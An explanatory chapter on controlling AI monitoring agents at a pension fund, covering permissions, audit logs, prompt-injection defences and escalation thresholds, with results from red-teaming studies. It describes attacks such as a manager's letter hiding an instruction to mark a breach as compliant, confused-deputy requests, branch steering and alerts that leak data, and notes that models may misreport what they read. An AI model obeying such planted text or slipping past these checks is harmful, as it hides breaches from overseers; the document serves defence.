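Running all four agents under one account would give each of them every permission that any of them needs, so the markets agent could read the size of the fund's private loans. The log would also show only that "the monitoring account" had opened a file, not which agent had used it. JPMorgan Chase wants firms to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software. Depending on the use, it also wants them to record who invoked, approved, configured or supervised the agent. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, likewise recommends identity management and access controls to keep agents' actions traceable and controllable.

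Each of the fund's agents therefore has its own identity and proves it with a credential, a piece of secret data that works like a password. The software issues a new credential for each document and cancels it after 15 minutes. Someone who copies a credential from a badly configured log can use it for at most 15 minutes, and only for the sources that the document requires. If the fund instead replaced a key once a year, a stolen copy could remain useful about 35,000 times as long. With such short-lived credentials, however, a slow run can lose its access halfway through, and a fault in the system that issues them stops all four agents at once.

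The fund must also decide whether an agent is acting in its own right or for a person. JPMorgan Chase separates independent agents from those that represent individuals and from privileged parts of a system, because each type has different implications for authorisation and accountability. When the portfolio agent starts its scheduled morning run, nobody has asked it a question, so only its mandate determines what it may read. When a colleague asks it something, it acts for her, and the fund allows only what both of them may do:

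permissions for the request = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

Suppose a share trader asks the agent why the fund's exposure to a company has risen. The cause is a new private loan, which the agent is allowed to read about but the trader isn't. If the agent used its own permissions, its answer would pass that information across the barrier between lending and trading. The intersection also prevents an agent from gaining its user's permissions. Helen Marsh, who owns the external-manager agent, can read managers' fee schedules, but the agent can't, even when it works for her.

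### The dispute over "synthetic employees"

In its July letter, JPMorgan Chase objected to the FSB draft's idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees", which the FSB later dropped. The bank accepted that some ways of attributing actions may resemble controls on staff, but it wanted firms to focus on the capabilities they need for attribution, accountability and oversight. It also opposed treating agents as ordinary software accounts, which execute fixed instructions, because agents choose their own tools and actions.

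Comparing an agent to a new employee has some merit, because institutions already know how to give an employee a manager, limit her access to what her role requires and withdraw it on the day she leaves. They tend to be less careful with software accounts, which can stay active for years after everyone has forgotten what they were for.

But many controls on staff rely on facts about people that don't hold for agents. An analyst cannot work at 200 desks overnight, and she doesn't change when a supplier updates a model. Counting an agent as an employee could seriously weaken rules that require two approvals. A department could let one agent approve another's request, and two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. JPMorgan Chase seems to have the better argument. The fund copies the useful procedures, such as a register with an owner and an end date for every agent, and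 accepts approvals only from people.

### Three rules for the portfolio agent

Three rules cover most of what the portfolio agent's mandate allows:

```
RULE 1   IF    tool = read
         AND   source IN {holdings, loan amounts,
                          bond terms, internal limits}
         THEN  auto-execute

RULE 2   IF    tool = send_case
         AND   queue = review
         AND   recipient = empty
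         THEN  observe

RULE 3   IF    tool = propose_link
         AND   evidence IN bond terms opened during this run
         THEN  escalate to an operations analyst

OTHERWISE      deny
```

Rule 2 requires the recipient field to be empty because the software selects the recipient from the fund's fixed list. Two more rules, for calculating exposure and for writing to the agent's own log, would look much like rule 1.

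In the earlier example of a hidden breach, a company's shares and its finance subsidiary's bonds together exceed the 5% limit. The agent proposes four actions:

| Proposed action | Matching rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the terms of the subsidiary's bonds | 1 | Auto-execute: the software returns the terms, which include the parent company's guarantee |
| Send a case to the review queue: "Combined exposure 5.4%, limit 5%" | 2 | Observe: the case enters the queue, and the owner may inspect it in her weekly sample |
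| Propose a link between the two companies, citing the bond terms | 3 | Escalate: the link takes effect only if an analyst accepts it |
| Raise the warning level from 4.5% to 4.9% | None | Deny |

The reviewers receive the case immediately, even if the analyst does not accept the link until the afternoon. The last action fails because no rule mentions warning levels, and the check refuses anything the rules do not allow.

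The check does not verify that a report is true. If the agent had added the positions wrongly and reported 6.4%, rule 2 would have let the case through. If the agent had never opened the bond terms, there would have been nothing to check.

### What tests of such checks have found

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules of the same kind, which specify the tools an agent may use and the inputs it may give them. The check blocks any call that matches no rule. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, which includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The rules allow the agent to send the user a Slack message but do not allow it to send email, so the check blocks the forwarding and the agent finishes the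 task.

Since a personal assistant gets a different task each time, Progent has a language model draft the rules and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program then uses exact logic to check whether a revision permits anything new. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs explicit approval, which institutions can assign to a person. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data, only 6% of revisions needed approval. A monitoring agent does the same job every day, so the fund can write the agent's rules by hand instead of having a model draft them.

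Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, deal with a different difficulty, how to grant access to part of a system. They arrange data in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day in a calendar, and attach each permission to a place in it. For every request, the application works out what the agent needs, and the check subtracts what the agent already has:

remaining = need − have

The check grants access only if the agent's permissions cover everything the request needs. At the pension fund, permission to read Manager(17)::Contract::Clause(key people) would cover that clause and nothing else in the contract. The method depends on correctly identifying what each request needs. If a calendar application reports that a request needs January when it also returns events from February, AC4A lets the February events through. Overlapping permissions can also be misleading, because withdrawing an agent's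 access to October has no effect if the agent still has access to the whole year.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These two cases show that the method works on real applications, but not how often it would stop an attack or obstruct legitimate work.

Progent's basic rules and AC4A's permissions apply to one request at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence of requests that each look acceptable, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent to detect such sequences. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy that programs cannot override limits what they can do. Administrators label each tool by its sensitivity, whether it reads or changes things, and whether its output comes from a trusted source. During a run, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves and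 compares it with forbidden patterns. For example, it blocks any flow of unfiltered outside information to a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes.

Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to test SEAgent against attacks, covering 74 tools, and API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks, to measure its effect on legitimate tasks. With SEAgent's memory component on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, a difference they call modest, and from 74% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools. In another version of the test, with the memory off, SEAgent scored higher than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool and on those with three or more, but lower on tasks with two. It wrongly blocked about 5% of the tasks with at least three tools and none of the others.

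The two wrongly blocked tasks involved an agent that consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid the problem. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also give attackers a way in. A financial institution should change two other features of SEAgent. It allows any action that matches no pattern, and it lets a user who receives a warning choose to "always allow" the same path.

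| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the check | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Usefulness maintained, by their account |
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% → 3.9% | Usefulness maintained, by their account |
| SEAgent, from Ji and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.1% → 0% | Measured separately on API-Bank: 73% → 68% correct tool calls with memory on |
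| Strict list of permitted actions, from *aiAuthZ* | AgentDojo's banking tasks, 20 pairs of task and attack | 0% → 0% | Completed tasks: 100% → 80% |

The bottom row, from two 2026 models, suggests that the large reductions in the rows above overstate how much a check helps today. The models proposed some tool calls that served the attacker, which the check blocked, but none of the attacks would have succeeded without it. The strict list still blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Twenty pairs are too few for precise rates, and the attack was a standard one that newer models may have learned to recognise.

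*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a better test for AgentDojo, in which testers insert the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, as though the attacker fully controlled the model. Whether the call gets through then depends on the permission check, so the test can expose a weak rule even when the model would have resisted the attack.

Strict rules should block less useful work for a monitoring agent than for a payment agent, because a monitoring agent needs only a few kinds of action. But a wrongly blocked request can cause the agent to miss a problem, for example if nobody adds a new manager's contract to the list of permitted sources. The fund therefore sends the owner a daily list of blocked requests, most of which will probably be due to errors in the rules.

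### When one agent asks another for help

An agent with few permissions can sometimes get one with more to act for it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Ji and colleagues demonstrated it with an outside supplier's search agent that had hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it broadcast the request to the other agents in the system, and the one controlling the lock opened the door. SEAgent stopped the attack by tracing the request back to the untrusted agent, although Ji and colleagues tested this defence only in a case study.

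If the pension fund let its markets agent send questions to its portfolio agent, the markets agent could ask, "Is our position in this company above 4%?" The answer would give it information about the size of a position, which it is not permitted to see, even though the portfolio agent had stayed within its own permissions.

The fund could prevent this with the intersection it uses for people. If agent A asks agent B, which asks agent C, the request may use only permissions that all three have:

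permissions for the chain = A ∩ B ∩ C

Permissions can then only shrink as the request passes between agents. The check depends on where a request began, so each message must carry a record of its origin that the agents can't alter. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping enough of these records to reconstruct who authorised an important action and how the authority changed along the way.

Intersecting permissions doesn't limit how often the agents use them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents. Each buys one item, which is within its own limit, but the user receives two. Preventing this requires a single count of purchases shared by all the agents in the chain.

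The fund avoids most of this for now because its mandates forbid agents to start other agents and it gives them no way to exchange messages. It stops them from reading each other's reports, since agents could also use these to pass on questions or instructions.

### When one approval leads to two actions

A single agent can also exceed an approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes an agent with a user's approval to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes it failed and requests it again. The first approval token works only once, but the system treats the second request as approved and issues a new token, and the user loses $1,000 in total.

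*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains why agents are prone to this. Retries, parallel work and delegation help agents cope with failures but undermine the assumption that each authorisation is used exactly once.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents propose a high-risk action again when its outcome is unclear. They tested models from three families on 282 actions, each with four kinds of unclear outcome, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous answer, and 24% after delegation or a restart.

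Every run was designed to have an unclear outcome, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. If 1% of approved actions had unclear outcomes and agents repeated 39.8% of those, 1,000 approvals would lead to about four repeated requests, and even four extra payments a year would be hard to explain to an auditor.

Permission rules alone do not solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent and two similar systems let through every repeat that arrived with a new token, because they check whether an action is allowed and keep no count of its use. The solution that worked keeps a durable record of each approval and how many times the agent may use it:

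1. When a person approves an action, the software stores the exact action, the approval and the permitted number of uses, here one. A repeated request finds this record and doesn't create another.
2. Before acting, the software marks the use as "prepared". If two copies of the agent try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. The software sends the action to the receiving system with a fixed reference number, known as an idempotency key.
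4. When a receipt with the same number comes back, the software marks the use as "committed". If no receipt arrives, it tries again with the same number, and the receiving system returns the earlier result instead of acting twice.

Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the software in 12,000 different ways. They found no duplicate actions when the receiving system recognised the reference number, but duplicates occurred when it did not. An ordinary central database with the same records worked as well as their more elaborate design, which should make it easier for an institution to build this itself.

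*PACE* (2026) requires the software to save a permanent record of a request before sending it. If the record exists only in memory, a crash can erase it after the request has been sent. The software would then restart with no record of the request and repeat an action that nobody can undo.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that withdrawing the approval blocks a retry but does not establish whether the first request went through. Until someone finds out, the institution should keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the approval behind it.

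The fund's agents can't make payments, but staff approve their corrections. The fund writes each correction as a final state wherever it can. If the software executes "set the holding to 30,000 shares" twice, the holding is still right. Executing "add 10,000 shares" twice creates an error that the portfolio agent may report as a breach.

The approval record cannot correct a wrong tool description. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action. Someone at the fund who knows the system therefore checks every tool's label by hand.

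### The audit log

Each agent keeps a log of what it read and concluded, as its mandate requires. The permission check writes a separate audit log. Shah and Kathrotia want the code around the model to produce such records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also note that existing logs of agents' work often lack the information an investigator needs. Other researchers examined one set of logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included times.

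The fund's audit log records, for every proposed action:

- the time, the agent, the run and the person it acted for, if any
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the rules
- the tool and its inputs
- the documents the agent had read by then
- the matching rule and the outcome
- any approval, who gave it and how many times the agent has used it.

To make tampering visible, the software links the entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes it. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

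hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters Tuesday's entry about a blocked request, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. But an intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the fund sends the latest fingerprint to its external auditor each evening.

The records take little space or time to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, they averaged 524 bytes each, and recording an action typically took 22 millionths of a second. If the fund's agents made 15 tool requests for each of their 2,000 daily items, they would add about 16 megabytes to the log each day and spend less than a second in total writing it. The documents themselves need separate storage.

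Shah and Kathrotia also compared types of log on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a reused approval or an instruction hidden in a document. Checks on a log of tool calls alone found 17% of the faults. Checks on their fuller log, which also records what goes into and out of the agent's memory, found 98% with no false alarms. They planted the kinds of fault they had designed their log to capture, so an institution would probably catch a smaller share of faults nobody had anticipated. The comparison still gives the fund good reason to record what an agent had read before each action.

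That record also helps the fund find out why the agent missed a problem, which determines what to fix. If the fund learns in May that a manager's founder left in February, it can find out whether the agent never opened the February letter, the check blocked its request for the contract, or the agent had both documents and still reported nothing.

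## Protecting the agent from misleading text and data

A monitoring agent can open the right documents, stay within its permissions and still fail to report a problem because someone wrote a document to mislead it. This risk is greater in monitoring than in most work because the monitored party often writes what the agent reads. An external manager writes the quarterly letter that should tell the pension fund a founder has left. A company drafts its own filings, and an employee who breaches an internal limit usually writes the explanation attached to the exception. They all know more about the problem than the fund does, and they may lose money or standing if the agent reports it.

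### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a problem of authority because the text changes what the agent does even though whoever wrote the text has no right to direct the agent. For example, a manager may tell the fund what it bought last quarter, but may not tell the fund's software how to classify the purchase.

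Language models are prone to this because they receive the developer's instructions and the outside text in a single input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that no reliable mechanism keeps the two separate. An attacker does not need access to the fund's systems. Placing content where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record, is enough, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, gives the highest priority to injected text from external reports and web content.

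Most research on prompt injection deals with unwanted actions, such as a payment to the attacker or a leaked file. A manager trying to hide a problem would gain more from an instruction that keeps the agent from acting. If the model accepts a sentence saying that a matter is closed, the agent doesn't escalate it, and the permission check has no request to block.

### Misleading text that contains no instruction

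Suppose a manager's five equal-sized portfolios returned 9%, 8%, 7%, −4% and −10% last year. The average is 2%, but a letter that covers only the best three can truthfully report an average of 8%. A filter that looks for injected instructions will correctly pass this letter, because it contains none.

The external-manager agent's mandate leaves returns to other staff, but selective reporting can still mislead the agent about whether a manager complies with the contract. A letter may list the ten largest holdings, all of which comply, and omit an eleventh that does not. Forged documents raise the same difficulty, since a forged approval can be worded like an ordinary one. *FinHarness* (2026) lists document fabrication among four broad families of attack on financial agents.

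Filters are also unreliable at finding attacks. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three safety models as guards for financial agents. The best detected 61% of attacks but wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Another flagged 44% of legitimate requests but only 37% of attacks. At a false alarm rate of 30%, the pension fund's 2,000 daily items would add about 600 cases to a queue with room for 108. The attacks in these tests came as users' requests, so the rates may differ for text hidden in letters, but they are poor enough that the fund does not rely on a filter.

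### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the view that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until someone can reliably detect it, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes input that the institution cannot trust.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

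The most damaging attacks need all three, because the attacker has to get text to the agent, reach something valuable through the agent and make the agent use it. If a task requires all three, Meta wants either human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

All four of the pension fund's agents have properties A and B:

| Agent | A: text the fund cannot trust | B: confidential data |
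|---|---|---|
| Markets | Company announcements, news | Names of the companies held |
| Portfolios | Bond terms drafted by issuers | Holdings, sizes of private loans |
| External managers | Managers' letters and notices | Contract clauses |
| Governance exceptions | Explanations from staff who breached a rule | Committee minutes, waiver register |

The governance agent reads text written by people it monitors, such as a colleague's explanation of his own breach. This is easy to miss when classifying the agent, because all its documents come from inside the fund or from known suppliers.

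Therefore, none of the four agents may have property C. If the portfolio agent could email a bond's issuer to ask about a guarantee, a passage in the issuer's document might lead it to include the fund's holdings and loans in the email. Instead, the agent can draft such questions, and a person can check the recipient and text before sending them. Web searches also count as outside communication.

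Meta allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session if it cannot switch back. The markets agent could search the web for news about every company in an index, without knowing which ones the fund owns. The software would then cut the agent's outside connection before giving it the list of holdings.

Strictly speaking, adding an entry to the log or the review queue also changes state. The fund exempts both actions because neither sends anything outside the fund or alters a record that others rely on. This exemption is a judgement call, and it is safe only if the alerts contain nothing harmful.

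Meta says the rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. For an assistant that books travel, a wrong answer may well be less serious than a stolen password, but the fund runs a monitoring agent for its answers. This limit therefore matters more for monitoring than for most uses, because the agent can fully obey the rule and still miss the problem.

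### Keeping the reader away from the tools

The fund assumes that some documents will fool the model and tries to limit what follows. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a design with two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads that text and returns its findings in a strict, data-only format. The fund splits its external-manager agent along these lines:

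1. The software tells the coordinator, the part with the tools, that a letter from manager 17 has arrived. The coordinator does not receive the text.
2. The coordinator asks the reader, a separate model run without tools, to compare the letter with the relevant contract clauses.
3. The reader fills in a form.
4. Ordinary code rejects any answer that the form does not allow.
5. The coordinator receives the form and either sends a case or asks for another comparison, for example with last quarter's letter.

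For a manager with three key people, the form asks whether each one is in post, has stepped back, has left, or is unclear. It asks whether control of the firm has changed and whether the manager is investing outside its guidelines, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the options. It also asks whether the text tries to direct whoever processes it, yes or no, and on which page the evidence appears. Leaving the page numbers aside, the number of possible forms is

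4³ × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,152

Any of these entries may be wrong, but the coordinator cannot receive an instruction through them, such as one to copy a contract. Adding a free-text "summary" field would remove this protection, because the reader could repeat a hidden instruction there. However, a fixed form prevents the reader from reporting a worrying fact that doesn't fit any of its fields.

### CaMeL and its results

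CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the same idea. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program before any model reads a document. At the pension fund, the program might fetch the letter, have the reader fill in the form, and send a case if the answers call for one. Other software then runs the program, and text in the letter cannot add steps to it.

Isolation alone would still let an attacker change the data passed to a correctly chosen tool, such as the address on a planned email. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels against the request and allows or denies the call.

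*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and no attack succeeded with any of five models. But when there was no attack, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed from 15 to 6 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and from 9 to 7 with Claude Haiku 4.5. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences, partly because the programs it writes are long. Most of the ten defences that *AutoDojo* tested either remained insecure against attackers who adapt their text to the defence or made the agent much less useful.

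In tests by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), CaMeL gave the newest models little extra protection and still made them less successful at their work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* divided AgentDojo's tools, including the banking ones, among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

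A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a model is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect the particular attacks in the test. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in its trials, but the agent had often put off financial actions that its instructions left vague. Rates were higher in the *FinVault* tests, which used financial cases modelled on regulatory violations, with averages from 6.7% to 50% across ten models, mostly from 2025.

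The wording of the task also matters. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the user specified the whole task. The rate was 88% when the user let the document determine the action, for example by asking the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them, although that group had only 24 cases. This is another reason to write the agent's job as a question, such as "Does this letter show that a key person has left?", so that the manager has no action to choose.

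A fixed plan suits monitoring better than it suits general office work. Since the job is the same every day, the fund's engineers can write the program by hand and test it, which should avoid much of the lost usefulness. But unlike the Norwegian fund's screening tools, a fixed program can follow only the leads the engineers foresaw.

A more serious gap is that outside data can decide which planned branch of a CaMeL program runs, even though it cannot add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. In the pension fund's program, "send no case" is one of the planned branches, so a letter that fools the reader into answering "no" makes the program send no case without breaking any rule.

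### The alert as a channel

An alert can carry outside text to a recipient that trusts it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. Neither of these agents followed the instruction. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data outside.

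The solution was to send instructions and data through separate channels and use software to keep outside data out of the instruction channel. No attacks succeeded with this setup, compared with an average of 0.2% when each agent was protected separately.

The pension fund's agents cannot message one another, but their alerts all reach the same queue. Misleading text in an alert could influence the people who review that queue, as well as any agent that someone may later connect to sort or summarise it. For example, a sentence claiming that compliance has already looked at the matter could easily sway a reviewer with 30 cases left to read.

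So the coordinator does not write the alert in its own words. Ordinary code assembles it from fixed parts:

- the manager, document number and date, which come from the fund's own systems
- the type of case and the answers on the form
- up to 500 characters from the page the reader cited, which code copies from the original and marks as the manager's words.

The alert displays the passage as plain text, without working links or images, because opening them could contact an outside server. Any agent that later processes the queue would receive only the fixed fields.

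### Recording where data came from

A statement often loses its source as it moves through a system. For example, a summary shortens "The manager says the fund approved this position" to "the fund approved this position", and next quarter the agent reads it as fact. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this kind of loss happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory to show its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

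The labels must come from ordinary code. When the fund's software fetches a letter, it records the source from its own request and ignores any statement of origin in the letter. This matters because outside text can also pass for trusted data, such as a sender's name. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, and found that many defences against hidden instructions miss it.

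The safe rule is to give a summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but then one outside letter lowers the trust level of everything summarised with it. The external-manager agent avoids this by reading the manager's last four letters in their original form, each with its own trust label.

With labels in place, fixed rules can determine what each source may establish. For example, a manager's letter can raise suspicion about the manager, but only the fund's waiver register can establish that the fund approved something.

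### Checking claims against an independent source

A claim may be false or incomplete even if a label shows who made it. The FSB draft asks institutions to keep the data they use with AI accurate, complete, reliable and secure. A letter from the monitored party cannot meet that standard by itself.

For investments, the natural independent source is the custodian, whose records show what the manager bought. The external-manager agent has no access to holdings, so the fund uses ordinary code to check each manager's custodian records every night against the guidelines that can be written as simple rules, such as a ban on unlisted companies. This check catches the eleventh holding that the letter left out.

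The comparison has to run for every manager, whatever the agent concluded. If it ran only after the reader found something suspicious, a letter that fooled the reader would also prevent the comparison.

Two sources are independent only if they don't rely on the same person. The custodian knows how many shares of an unlisted company the fund owns, but the price in its records may come from the manager. A news article may repeat the manager's press release. The fund's staff can confirm a key person's departure by checking a public register of licensed professionals or by calling the firm at the number in its contract, rather than the one in the letter announcing it.

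Some claims have no good independent source. For example, custody records cannot show that a founder has kept his title but stopped making decisions. For such claims, the fund depends on the reader, the news and its own staff's meetings with the manager.

### A letter that claims the fund's approval

Suppose manager 17's contract forbids shares in unlisted companies, but the manager's letter for the first quarter of 2027 mentions a stake in an unlisted battery maker. The letter's appendix includes a sentence falsely stating that the fund has already approved the breach and instructing any automated system to record the position as compliant.

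| Defence | What it does with this letter | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | It may flag the sentence | The manager could drop the instruction and keep the false claim, which the filter would pass |
| Reader without tools | The sentence cannot close a case or change the waiver register | The reader may answer "no" to the question about guidelines |
| Fixed form | The claim of approval has no field, so it never reaches the coordinator | The reader may still answer "no" |
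| No outside messages, under the Rule of Two | The agent cannot send the manager anything | The rule does not affect the reader's answer |
| Source labels | A rule rejects the approval because it comes from the manager | The rule has no effect if nobody opens a case |
| Custodian check | Code finds the unlisted shares and no approval in the waiver register, and opens a case | The custodian may have classified the company wrongly |

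If the reader ignores the instruction, it reports a possible breach and notes that the text tries to direct whoever processes it. The fund treats such an attempt as a hard trigger. If the sentence misleads the reader, only the custodian check alerts a person to the breach. The fund would not have this protection for a guideline that code cannot test, such as the requirement to invest in "companies of sound financial standing".

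Honest managers also mention approvals. If the investment committee had really approved the stake, the custodian check would find the entry in the waiver register and attach it to any case the reader had opened. The reviewer could then confirm that the approval covers this company and has not expired.

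## Deciding what the agent must pass to a person

The pension fund's reviewers can't read most of the 2,000 daily items, so the fund has to decide in advance which ones must reach a person. The agent always escalates items that meet certain conditions, called hard triggers. For the rest, the fund compares the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### Hard triggers

Across its four agents, the fund uses six kinds of hard trigger:

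| Hard trigger | How the software detects it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit breach | Code adds up the positions and compares the total with the limit | Exposure to one company reaches 5.4% against a limit of 5% |
| Formal notice of a key person's departure or a change of control | Managers must send such notices on a standard form, which code recognises | A manager gives notice that another firm has bought it |
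| Missing, stale or unreadable data | Code compares arrival dates with a calendar and checks that the agent could read every page | A manager's letter has not arrived 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| Conflicting sources | Code compares the same fact in two systems | The custodian records 30,000 shares and the fund's own ledger 20,000 |
| Instruction-like text | The reader model answers "yes" to that question on its form | An appendix tells automated systems to record a position as compliant |
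| Needed action outside the mandate | The permission check refuses a request and the agent cannot finish the item | The governance agent needs minutes that it may not read |

Missing data is the easiest of these to overlook. An agent that examines letters only as they arrive won't flag one that doesn't come, and a manager in trouble has a reason to write late. Stale data can be worse, because the markets agent will run normally on last Friday's prices and report that nothing has moved.

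The fund doesn't let the agent resolve a conflict between two sources by explaining it. A model can usually produce a plausible explanation, but it may be wrong, and the conflict may be the only sign of a problem. Code ignores differences too small to matter, such as rounding, and escalates the rest to a person.

The trigger for instruction-like text is weaker than the others because, although code escalates every "yes" on the form, a model has to detect the text first.

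A refused request already appears on the owner's daily list, but the item the agent was checking still needs an answer. The agent must not record that item as harmless just because it couldn't open the document it needed. JPMorgan Chase similarly recommends defining when an agent should stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person.

Hard triggers also take up review time, so the fund groups cases that share a cause. If a price feed fails and affects 600 bonds, the reviewers receive one case about the feed.

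### The cost rule

For an item without a hard trigger, let p be the probability that it contains a real problem, c the cost of a review and L the loss that a review would avoid. If nobody reviews the item, the fund expects to lose p × L. If someone does, the fund pays c. A review is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > c, which means p > c / L

The fund estimates that a review costs $20 and avoids a loss of $2,000 when the problem is real, so its threshold for review is 20 / 2,000 = 1%. An item with a 3% chance of being a real problem has an expected loss of $60, so it is worth a $20 review. At 0.3%, the expected loss is $6, which is less than the review would cost.

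The threshold for escalation is lower than most people would guess. An agent should escalate a letter that is 98% likely to be harmless, even though a model asked "Is this a problem?" would reasonably answer no.

L covers only the part of the loss that a review can still prevent. If a founder's departure would cost the fund $50,000 and a prompt review can prevent only $2,000 of that, L is $2,000. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the real problems they see, reviewing a real problem prevents $1,600 on average, and the threshold rises to 1.25%.

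*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for mistakes of this kind when a junior agent can hand its task to a more capable "senior" one. At the last step, the junior should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. If the senior is right 95% of the time and γ is 1% of L, the cutoff is 94%. The cutoff is higher earlier in the task because escalating also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

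The cost rule comes from research on pattern recognition, where a machine sorts items into classes and may decline to classify some of them. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for declining and showed how the error rate and the share of declined items are related. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also credits Chow with the version based on costs, in which the machine should decline when the expected cost of classifying an item exceeds the cost of declining. For a monitoring agent, classifying an item as harmless has an expected cost of p × L, and declining means paying c for a review.

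Chow's rule assumes that the machine has the correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The fund has a similar reason to set separate cutoffs for different types of case, since an agent may overestimate the danger of a staff change and underestimate the danger of a lapsed waiver.

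DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models, but state it as the chance of being correct. An agent should act on its own judgement only if that chance is at least 1 − c/L, which is 99% with the fund's figures. They also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of any systematic bias in the agent's estimates.

### Learning to defer

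Chow's rule is based on how likely the machine is to be wrong, while learning to defer also takes into account how likely the person is to be right. Developers train a system on past cases for which they have the model's answer, the person's answer and the truth, and the system learns to pass people the cases they handle better than the model does. Suppose the agent misjudges 10% of the items that depend on a vague contract clause, and reviewers misjudge 12% of them. Sending those items to a reviewer would not reduce errors, however unsure the agent is, but sending them to a lawyer who misjudges only 3% would.

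A simpler method is to train a small separate model to predict when the language model is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to content moderation. The predictor used the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. Software then escalated a case if the predicted chance of a correct answer was too low.

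On a set of English texts, using the best single signal to decide when to escalate cost $132 with GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than the $127 it cost to trust the model every time. The trained predictor cut the cost to $38 and escalations from 331 to 148. It beat the single signals for all seven models tested on text, but for only six of the nine tested on short videos.

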